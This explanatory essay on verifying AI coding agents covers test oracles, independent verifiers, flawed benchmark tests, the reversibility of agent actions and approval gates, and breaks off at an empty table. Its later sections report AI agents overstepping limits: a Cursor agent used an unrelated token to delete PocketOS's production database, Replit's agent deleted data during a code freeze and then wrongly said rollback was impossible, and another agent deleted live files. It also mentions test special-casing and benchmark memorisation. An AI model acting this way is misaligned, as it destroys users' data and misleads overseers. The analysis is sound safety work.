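Hiding the tests from the agent doesn't help if the tests are wrong. A test consists of an input and a judgement of what the program should do with it. Testers call the source of that judgement a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is the *oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes several kinds of oracle. A crash is nearly always a fault, so a fuzzer looking for crashes needs no other oracle. A formal specification can settle what the output should be, and an earlier version of the program can sometimes be used instead. When none of these is adequate, a person has to decide.

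An oracle can be wrong in two directions. Write $D(a)$ for "the oracle accepts behaviour $a$" and $G(a)$ for "behaviour $a$ really is right":

$$\text{sound: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

An unsound oracle accepts some wrong behaviour, so the gate lets a false completion through. If the oracle is incomplete, it rejects some right behaviour, and an honest agent may be unable to close its task. Deng's theorem about completion gates assumes soundness but not completeness. Barr and colleagues point out that an oracle can't, in general, be both sound and complete, and that nobody knows the ground truth $G$ except in trivial cases.

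### One misreading, two files

Suppose the shop's owner lets customers save up to five addresses besides their home address, but the agent counts the home address as one of the five. It writes code that refuses a sixth address in total and a test that expects the refusal, so the test passes. Even a gate that runs this test on a clean machine, protects the test file and ties the result to the exact commit would close the task. The same thing could have happened with the two swapped fields in Philipp's SSH program.

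*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop features over several stages, shows that this is common. In 239 stages where an earlier failure was not the cause, the agent's own tests covered every criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification explained 54.4% of these cases, and a missed case or partial implementation another 24.3%. The agents' own test results were also poor predictors of the hidden test results. Among stages where the agent's final tests passed in some runs and failed in others, the code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's tests passed and 47.9% when they failed.

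More rounds of testing and repair don't necessarily help. The agent in *TDD-Agent* (2026) generates tests, runs them and uses the failures to improve its program. Most of its unsuccessful programs passed the generated tests and failed the held-out ones. When a test fails, the agent must work out whether the code or the test is wrong, and it may change correct code to pass an incorrect test.

### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

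Having someone else write the tests helps only if that person makes different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested a closely related assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority's output. The reliability calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently.

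Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before being run on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 in all gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But there were 1,255 inputs on which at least two versions failed, including two on which eight failed. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, only about 130 inputs would be expected to make two or more fail.

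One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if that point is at an end and 180° if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. They also warned that their result came from a single application, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines.

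Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 versions written by agents. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, although independent failures at the same rates would have left less than one.

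Mixing models makes shared failures less common but doesn't remove them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, but far more than chance would predict. A vote among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with less than 30% when all five came from one model.

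These experiments compared programs rather than tests, but a test author has to read the same specification and reason about the same hard cases. If the agent writing the code and the agent writing the tests both count the home address as one of the five, the code and tests will agree on that point whether or not that reading is correct.

### Four gaps

Sion and April identify four gaps between what a customer wants and what the software does in use. As before, $R$ is the requirement, $S$ the specification, $W$ the assumptions about the environment and $P$ the program.

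| Gap | Between | Example in the shop | What can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | $R$ and $S$ | The specification doesn't say whether the home address counts | A person's decision |
| Conformance | $S$ and $P$ | The label shows an address the customer didn't pick | Verification |
| Evaluation | Visible tests and $S$ | No visible test saves a sixth address | Tests that the builder never sees |
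| Model | $W$ and production | Drivers don't read the second line of the label | Evidence from real use |

Checking the program against its specification can close only the conformance gap. Tests narrow that gap, and a formal proof can close it for everything the specification covers. Held-out tests address the evaluation gap as long as they remain secret. The other two gaps concern whether $S$ and $W$ were right to check against, which verification can't settle. The bill-splitting contract that let one person pay everything had a requirement gap, and a valid formal proof didn't reveal it.

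### The Verification Contract

Sion and April propose exposing the requirement gap early with a *Verification Contract*, which an agent can draft but a person must approve before the builder writes any code. Unlike the contract of a single function, it covers the whole product. While the specification states what the software must do, the Verification Contract states what the verifier must demonstrate before the team accepts the software. For each requirement, it lists *guarantees*, which are claims specific enough to be proved false, and the evidence needed to support them.

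One of their example requirements is that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. A customer presses "Pay", the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the app sends the request again. The operation should be *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The server can recognise the repeat by an *idempotency key*, an identifier that both requests carry. A contract for this requirement could include:

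- **Guarantee:** two requests from the same user with the same key create one transaction.
- **Guarantee:** this still holds if the user logs in again between the two requests.
- **Evidence:** tests of many generated sequences of payments, timeouts and retries, which must also detect every fault planted in the code that compares keys.
- **Open question:** is an empty key valid?

The open question goes to a person, so the builder doesn't quietly choose an answer.

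The verifier then works in two phases. In the first, it sees the specification, the contract and the program's public interface, but not the code, so it can't copy the builder's interpretation into its tests. Those tests can't be changed afterwards. In the second phase, the verifier reads the code and adds tests that target it, using methods such as mutation testing and fuzzing. For a critical guarantee, a formal proof can replace the tests as evidence. The verifier never repairs the program, because that would make it a second builder. If it finds a violation, it sends the builder the input, the observed behaviour and the guarantee that failed, but not the test itself.

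At the end, a report lists each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. In the sample report, the payment requirement is violated because a timeout followed by a retry leaves two transactions in the database. It also lists one unverified case, several servers handling retries at the same time, which the test environment can't reproduce. There is no overall score because nobody has established how to combine such different kinds of evidence.

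### What a fresh verifier found

The contract and report are illustrations that the paper's study did not use. The study tested the independent verifier, which worked directly from the specification, on three small Python services with ten requirements each. Sion and April wrote the service for documents and payments, Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote one for booking rooms, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote one for lending equipment. The services had 46 planted faults in total. Each fault was a small change that made a correct program fail the hidden tests while still passing the visible ones.

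Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the builder and wrote each service from its specification five times, along with its own tests. The verifier was either a second copy of Sonnet 5.5, with no access to the builder's conversation, or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table shows how many planted faults each set of tests detected, and how often a gate that required every test to pass would have blocked the builder's final program. All 15 final programs were correct, so every block would have been a mistake.

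| Author of the tests | Faults detected | Correct programs blocked | Blocked after a harness repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, code hidden | 90.6% | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, code visible | 93.7% | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, both phases | 95.4% | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

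The improvement from 85.1% to 95.4% came from a few faults. Detection was equal for 34 of the 46, and the fresh verifier did better on 11 of the other 12. On the equipment service, detection did not differ. Where the verifier helped, the builder had usually implemented a subtle interaction correctly but had not tested it. For example, two planted faults tied a payment key or a page marker to the login session instead of the user. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the verifier caught them in six of the ten cases.

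GPT-5.5 detected no more faults than the builder's own tests. It did worse than the fresh Sonnet verifier on 13 faults and better on none. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may just be worse at this kind of testing. The result also doesn't conflict with Nogueira and colleagues' findings, because a different model should help most when the builder has misread the specification, and this builder never did.

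The builder produced no faulty programs, so the study could measure only how often the gate blocked good releases, not how often it stopped bad ones. With the verifiers' tests, it blocked good releases in 42 of 60 cases. Most of those blocks came from a defect in the experiment's harness, which called every test function without arguments. Tests designed to run on several sets of inputs therefore crashed on every program, including the correct reference. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests counted as invalid. The defect was discovered because a builder rejected the supposed counterexamples and explained that the harness had called the functions incorrectly. A harness that reported "could not run" separately from "failed" would have exposed the defect sooner.

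Even after the repair, the strictest version of the gate blocked eight correct programs. Only 0.7% of that verifier's tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release. If each of 100 tests had an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of all correct programs would fail at least one. A builder therefore needs a way to dispute a test, and someone else has to settle the dispute.

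The fresh verifier also found gaps in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left open whether an empty payment key was valid. When Sonnet began without seeing the code, it flagged this gap in eight of ten runs, while the builder never did.

### Tests written by people

Tests written by people are often wrong too, even after careful review. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real GitHub issues. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removing those with flawed tests or descriptions. OpenAI later had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

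The most common problem, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a valid solution that used another function name failed before any test ran. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered behaviour that was not in the description. For example, one description reported a single fault in a SymPy function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

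OpenAI chose 138 tasks that a model had often failed, so the 59.4% found to be flawed isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But those 82 tasks mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 were flawed. Some models passed flawed tests because they had memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced a setting that the tests needed but the description didn't require.

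OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the full benchmark, which found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable.

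Most of these flaws make a test reject correct work. The second OpenAI audit also found tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the automated review chose it in only 4.1%. This flaw is easy to overlook because no test fails. OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution. A team that reuses such tests for its completion gate can expect similar flaws.

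A test can also require a mistake. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), agents rebuilt existing apps to match reference tests. In two cases, the reference had recorded a value from a web page at the wrong moment, and the agents built the error into the new app. The two cases may share a cause, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

Some conflicts between a description and its tests can be caught before the builder starts. *SpecGuard* (2026) has one model turn the description into an executable specification in Lean, without seeing the tests. Another model translates the tests into Lean without correcting them. If the specification and a test disagree, Lean can check a formal proof that any program matching the specification must fail the test. The proof applies only to the generated specification, so the disagreement may come from the first model misreading the description. Someone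 still has to decide which side is right, but they have a specific conflict to look at.

### Testing the tests

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Repo*, put more work into checking their tests before using them. Their benchmark has 17 tasks based on existing open-source projects. An agent gets a product description and an empty folder, and has to build the whole project. It also gets a list of the public function names and commands that the hidden tests use, which prevents the `get_annotation` problem.

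The team checks whether the tests wrongly accept or wrongly reject solutions. A reference version adapted from the original project must pass, which shows that the tests accept at least one correct solution. Deliberately broken versions, empty projects and prohibited shortcuts must all fail. In each round of validation, a strong coding agent also attempts the task, and reviewers check whether the description states everything that the tests require.

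Only one of the first 11 tasks passed this process in the first round, and another needed four rounds. The defects included a test suite that accepted a program violating a rule against reading or writing files, and a rule about status codes that no test enforced. In another case, the supplied tools contained the original software, so an agent could have consulted it for answers.

The cause of a failure on the benchmark is still not always clear. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 387 of 388 tests on one task and received no credit. The team has not traced individual failed tests to their causes, so the one failure could be due to a fault in the program or another fault in the test suite.

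### What a person has to read

A person has to approve the specification, or a contract based on it, because only the customer or someone acting for them can say whether the home address counts. The approver also has to read the list of unverified matters and decide whether to accept the risk. If the builder disputes a test, the approver needs to see the test and the builder's objection, not just a message that the gate blocked the release.

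This may take much less effort than reading the code. Sion and April argue that a contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the length of the program. A rule that a retry must never charge a customer twice is just as short for a payment service with a million lines of code as for one with a thousand. *Zero2Repo* gives a rough idea of the time involved, reporting that the team spent one to two hours inspecting each task after the automated checks. But those tasks came from finished projects, whose behaviour had already settled most questions about what was right, and a new product has no such reference.

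A short document can still be hard to judge. For example, later reviewers found serious flaws in some SWE-bench Verified tasks, even though three experts had approved each of those tasks. No one has shown that people make better release decisions with an assurance report than with ordinary test results, and Sion and April call for a study of this.

Reviewers also have to look for what is missing. The sample contract for the documents service includes the question of whether an administrator may read everyone's documents. In the experiment, neither the builder nor any of the verifiers raised that question.

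## Which actions cannot be undone?

If the person who approves the shop's specification gets the address limit wrong, the team can change it a week later with little loss. The team can't correct the deletion of the old address column this way, so the harness has to recognise such actions and hold them for approval. Recognising them is hard because the same command may be easy to undo one day and impossible the next.

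### Restoring and compensating

An action is *reversible* if an available second action restores the earlier state. Write $a$ for the action and $a^{-1}$ for the one that undoes it. Doing $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ must have the same effect as doing nothing, written as id:

$$a^{-1} \circ a = \text{id}$$

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use this condition to sort an agent's actions into four classes:

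| Class | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action leaves the outside world unchanged | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file, which deleting it undoes |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a later action can make the result acceptable | Sending an email and then a correction, cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing makes up for the action, or only at a prohibitive cost | Settling a financial transaction, deleting unique data without a backup |

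"Read-only" would be a better name for the first class, because deleting a file, like the retried payment, is also idempotent in the usual sense.

A *compensating action* offsets an effect without erasing it, so unlike restoring the earlier state, it leaves someone with a loss. A refund returns the customer's money, but the customer may have gone without it for a week, and the shop may have lost a fee.

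Zhai and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable once an agent has taken a wrong compensable action, and that after a wrong irreversible action the user can't get everything they asked for. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they matter in practice. A more capable model can avoid sending the wrong email but can't unsend it, so teams using agents also need tools that support undoing actions, or a workflow that leaves irreversible steps until late.

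The team tested a way to limit the damage when a user changes their mind partway through a task. The agent goes back only as far as the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, a language model rated the quality of this approach 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for undoing everything possible and starting again, and 2.78 for carrying on without undoing anything. The approach discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting again. Every change of mind contradicted a compensable action, so the experiment didn't test recovery from irreversible ones.

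### When the same command changes class

A team can reverse the deletion of a database if it has a recent, tested backup that the agent's credentials can't reach. If the agent can reach the backup, the same mistake could destroy both copies. A backup is tested once somebody has restored the data from it and confirmed that the result works. Without a backup, the deletion is irreversible, and even with one, the team loses any changes made after the backup.

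Replacing a leaked password compensates for the leak but doesn't undo it. The old password stops working, but the owner can't make anyone who read it forget it, or take back data that a stranger copied before the change.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, include circumstances in a numerical score. They start from a definition in planning theory, where an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. A person who knows the tools then gives each undo step a score between 0 and 1:

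- An exact inverse gets a score close to 1, depending on how confident the person is in it.
- An inverse that works only under some condition gets a similar score if the condition currently holds, and 0 if it doesn't.
- A compensating action loses points for whatever it leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee.
- Using something up for good, or causing an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The score for the whole undo sequence $\pi$ is the lowest score of any step $u$ in it:

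$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

If undoing a task takes three steps with scores of 1, 0.99 and 0.81, the sequence scores 0.81. Adding a step that scores 0 lowers the sequence's score to 0, however easy the other steps are. The rule is sensible because a perfect backup of the shop's database cannot unsend an email.

An undo is only useful if it is still available when somebody notices the mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and found that the typical fault entered about 18% of the way through, and that the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. If the shop keeps daily backups for a week and finds the missing flat numbers on the tenth day, every remaining backup already contains the damage.

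### What remains after undoing

Many actions that coding agents take fall between fully reversible and irreversible. The periods in this table depend on the service and its settings, so the team should look them up before giving an agent access.

| Action | What undoes or offsets it | For how long | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a local file | Restoring a saved copy | While the copy exists | Usually nothing |
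| Making a local commit | Moving the branch back | While the earlier commit exists | Anything another program did with the new commit |
| Force-push (replacing a branch's shared history) | Pushing the old history from another copy | While somebody has that copy | Work that colleagues based on the replacement, and any deployment it triggered |
| Schema migration (changing a database's structure) | Reversing the change, or restoring a backup if it removed data | Until new data no longer fits the old structure, or the backup expires | Errors while the two structures didn't match |
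| Deleting data | Restoring a backup | Until the backup expires | Gaps for anything added after the backup |
| Releasing a package | Withdrawing it and releasing a corrected version | As long as the package registry permits | Copies that users have already installed |
| Sending an email | Sending a correction | Any time, but less useful once people have acted on it | The original, which people may have read or forwarded |
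| Making a payment | Requesting a refund | Until the provider's or recipient's deadline | Fees, delays and the risk of a refusal |
| Key rotation (replacing a secret key) | Reactivating the old key | Until somebody destroys it | Failures in programs that still used the old key |
| Deploying to production | Deploying the previous version | While that version works with the current database | Orders, emails and data that the faulty version produced |

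Deploying a program and replacing a key are easy to mistake for reversible actions. A team can easily put the old version of a program back online, but that doesn't cancel the orders that the new version sent to the wrong addresses. Reactivating an old key is unsafe if the team replaced it because of a leak.

### Making more actions reversible

A team can make some actions reversible before the agent starts. The simplest method is a *snapshot*, a copy of the current state. The harness in *L3M* (2026), designed for agents that extend their own abilities, saves a file's old contents before a file tool changes it, then groups the saves from each turn into one commit. The user doesn't have to rely on the agent to remember the old contents. But a snapshot restores only what it contains, and this one doesn't include outside systems. *L3M* classes file changes as reversible but says that nobody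 can undo a push to another machine.

*Soft deletion* hides data until a separate process permanently removes it after a delay of, say, 30 days. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or run that process. This protects against careless deletion but can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict between records that nobody can alter and the right to be forgotten.

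A *dry run* shows what a command would do without doing it. For example, it might show the shop's owner that the migration would delete 4,800 addresses, 300 of which have a flat number missing from the new table. This gives someone a chance to stop the deletion, though it doesn't make the deletion reversible. The result can become outdated if customers add addresses between the dry run and the real one.

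A *staged migration* postpones the irreversible part. For the shop's address feature, it could work like this:

1. Add the new table, but keep the old column.
2. Copy the old addresses, and save each customer's main address in both places from then on.
3. Compare the two sets, including the flat numbers.
4. Switch the checkout page to the new table.
5. After several weeks without problems, delete the old column.

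If the flat numbers go missing before the last step, the team can recover them from the old column. Customers' extra addresses don't fit in that column, so a return to the old page would hide them, but they would still exist in the new table. Maintaining two copies for a while is more work, and someone still has to approve the final deletion, but by then that person has several weeks of evidence.

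### A saga that fails at the third step

When a task affects several separate systems, one snapshot can't cover them all. For such cases, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* in 1987. It divides a long task into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each one with a compensating step. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the idea to language-model agents. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs the compensating steps for everything completed before it, starting with the most recent:

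$$C_{j-1},\; C_{j-2},\; \dots,\; C_1$$

Suppose the shop's agent releases the address feature in three steps:

| Step | Action $T_i$ | Compensation $C_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create the new table and copy the old addresses into it | Delete the new table |
| 2 | Put the new checkout page online | Put the old page back online |
| 3 | Register a new label layout with the courier | Cancel the registration |

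The courier rejects the layout, so $T_3$ fails without changing anything. The system runs $C_2$, which brings back the old page, and then $C_1$, which deletes the new table. The order matters because deleting the table first would leave customers with a checkout page that has no addresses to show. At the end, the old page is online, the old column is intact and the new table is gone, as before the release.

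But suppose the new page was online for ten minutes and 12 customers used it to save a second address. Those addresses were only in the new table, so the compensating step $C_1$ destroyed them and was itself irreversible. The agent should have exported the new addresses first or left the unused table in place.

This can happen because customers can see and use the result of one step before the saga finishes. Chang and Geng accept this so that long tasks can run without locking every system involved. The agent could reduce the risk by registering the label layout before putting the new page online. A rejection would then leave only a table that no customer has used.

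The example also assumes that $T_3$ clearly failed. If the connection drops before the courier replies, the agent has to check whether the registration exists before deciding what to compensate. *UndoBench* (2026) is designed to test this kind of recovery separately from ordinary success. It has 36 workflows and 36 faults that occur at different points around a change to an outside system. Compensation can also fail, so the system has to be able to retry it without, for example, refunding a customer twice.

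### What agent systems can undo

Chang and Geng's SagaLLM logs operations, their dependencies and their compensating steps outside the model, because a model can lose track of details in a long conversation. Their main example is a trip in which a failed flight booking leads the system to cancel the hotel and train. The experiments, however, used four planning problems. In one, a delayed flight forced a family to reschedule Thanksgiving dinner, and Claude 3.7 planned for the host to leave the oven unattended, although the instructions forbade it. SagaLLM handles such errors by returning to a saved state and planning again with all the constraints. This is useful, but changing a plan is much easier than getting a refund for a flight that has already been booked.

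Kang and colleagues describe STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each attempted repair, and an "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken. A measure of the fault's severity determines whether the repair stays or the Undo Agent reverses it. Kang and colleagues object that people can inspect the undo path only after the actions have run.

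In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) have the agent explore, act and validate in short cycles. The system keeps a cycle's changes only if they pass validation, and removes failed attempts from both the files and the agent's memory. It scored 74.6% on 104 data-analysis tasks, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model. When Sun and colleagues let failed attempts remain, the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. Discarding mistakes therefore seems to help agents complete their work as well as limit harm, at least on those tasks. The experiments only involved analyzing data files, so they don't show how well the system would handle sending an email or making a payment.

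Before each action, Kang and colleagues' system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and blocks the action if that sequence scores below 0.80. They tested it on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in eight of 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points out of a possible 1, but the two strongest did worse. In the shop, the system often blocked returns of delivered goods, which are hard to undo but which customers are entitled to request.

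The gains may not come from assessing reversibility. In one variant, the system recognised only exact inverses, and the airline's tools had none, so it blocked nearly every change. Its gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same experiments. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that the task scores don't measure prevented harm. Their software could also ask the user to confirm a change instead of refusing it, which is closer to an approval gate, but their records were too incomplete to compare the two approaches.

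Very few systems can undo anything outside themselves. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and only 27 had any rollback mechanism. That count covers three abilities: reverting the agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, which Ding and colleagues consider the rarest. Their collection is incomplete and focuses on memory, so the proportion may differ for coding agents.

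Restoring the agent's own state often isn't enough. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify their 95 failed runs. Under that classification, restoring the state would have been enough in 35 runs, while in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. In one run, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Resetting the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

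A reset can cause new harm. An agent restored to a point before it made a payment has no record of the payment and may make it again. Ordinary software prevents this with an idempotency key, which identifies repeated requests, but Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes a new request each time. If the software calculates the key from the request, a slight change in wording can produce a different key, and the second payment goes through. Ding and colleagues conclude that the system should record irreversible effects and reuse the recorded result after a reset instead of sending the request again.

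The record needed to undo an agent's actions also has to survive a crash. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) reviews several undo systems and notes that they keep this record inside the running program that wrote it. In the paper's experiment, a harness built this way lost every session affected by the fault.

### Why commands are hard to classify

An approval gate that checks each command against a list of dangerous ones can miss irreversible actions, because a command's text may not reveal its effect. `python migrate.py` may change a test database or the live one, depending on a setting stored elsewhere. A command that runs the tests can delete real customers' records if someone has connected the tests to the live database. Reading the script helps, but the script may call other programs, and no procedure can determine for every program whether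 it will ever delete something.

Experts disagree even about simple actions such as fetching a web page. Zhai and colleagues class it as an action that changes nothing, whereas *L3M* lists it among the actions that nobody can undo. Both classifications are reasonable, because fetching a news article is harmless, but an agent that requests a web address containing a password has sent the password to whoever runs the site.

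A reversible action can also trigger an irreversible one. Merging a pull request only changes the main version of the code, and another commit can reverse it. But if every merge triggers a deployment, and the deployment runs the migration, the merge is a person's last chance to stop the column from being deleted. Similarly, cutting backup retention from 30 days to one deletes 29 backups overnight, and changing the setting back won't recover them.

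The gate therefore has to classify an action together with everything it sets off. Where that is impractical, the harness can limit what the agent can affect. *L3M* states a limit on how far each type of action can be undone, and permits pushes only to named destinations, which restricts where the code can go but doesn't make a push reversible. Similarly, if the shop's agent has no password for the live database, a misleading script can't use the agent's access to delete the customers' addresses. The safe default is to treat any remaining action with unclear effects as irreversible.

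## Why is it not enough to tell the agent to ask first?

The easiest approval gate to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never do anything destructive unless the user asks for it". Sentences like this can change behaviour a lot. Ghosh found that one line in the prompt almost eliminated Claude Sonnet 5.5's special-casing of tests. But in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, even though the company had given the agent written rules.

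### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by Jer Crane, the company's founder, who published it the day after the deletion. PocketOS was using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Crane describes these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the *staging environment*, a copy of the system for trying out changes.
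2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was not the one the system expected.
3. Without asking, it set out to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's software.
4. It looked for an *API token*, a secret string that lets a program give commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation, including deletion.
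5. It sent Railway one delete request. Railway's system carried it out immediately, and the volume turned out to hold the production database.
6. The volume's backups disappeared as well. Crane blames Railway for storing them on the same volume, and quotes its documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to Friday 24 April. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of these people. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

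Railway confirmed the part that involved its own systems. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the agent found on the user's machine a token with access to the whole account, and that the deletion ran at once and could not be undone. Railway's website would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, but the agent used an older route without the delay. Crane is the only source for what the agent was working on and why it went looking for a token.

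The two accounts conflict over the tokens and the backups. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower powers existed, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make it obvious which to choose. He says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say where the ordinary backups were stored.

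### How much data came back

Crane published his account before Railway recovered any data, which explains most of the conflict between later reports. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. By then, PocketOS had been without its data for about two days. Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

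Techzine, however, reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss". Both accounts match Crane's first post and neither mentions the later recovery, so a full recovery is more likely, although the evidence for it consists of statements by the two companies.

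PocketOS could not have counted on recovering its data. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. In shkumbin's thread, *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, Railway replied that it doesn't recover data lost through a user's own actions. PocketOS's deletion was reversible only because of a backup that Crane did not know about.

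### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, as did many headlines. A language model answers by generating text that fits the conversation, which by then included the rules, the deletion and Crane's question. The agent's statement that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging may therefore be true, or may just be a plausible explanation.

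The text is better evidence of what the rules said, because Crane separately confirms that they match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. The agent claimed to have broken a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands", but deleting a volume at a hosting company isn't a Git command. Whoever wrote the rule would surely have wanted it to cover the deletion, which is worse than a force-push, but a written rule covers only the cases its author thought of, and the agent has to work out the rest.

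An earlier case shows how wrong an agent can be about its own actions. In July 2025, the agent of Replit, a service for building apps, deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production data during a *code freeze*, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent later said that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself.

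### Similar cases

Replit's code freeze was an instruction that the software did not enforce. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, so an agent developing the app could reach the live data. The app was a demonstration, but it contained some real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones.

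In September 2026, a developer claimed that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* took the story from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so this is the least well-sourced of these cases. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained *junctions*, links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere. It followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. The deletion also damaged the project's Git history, and there was no remote copy. An instruction to ask before deleting live files would probably not have helped, because the agent seems to have mistaken them for test files.

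Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds examples from the company's internal incident log. It doesn't describe the agents' permissions in detail, so for these cases the table's last column gives a control that could have stopped the action. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that the control was missing.

| Case | What the agent did | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
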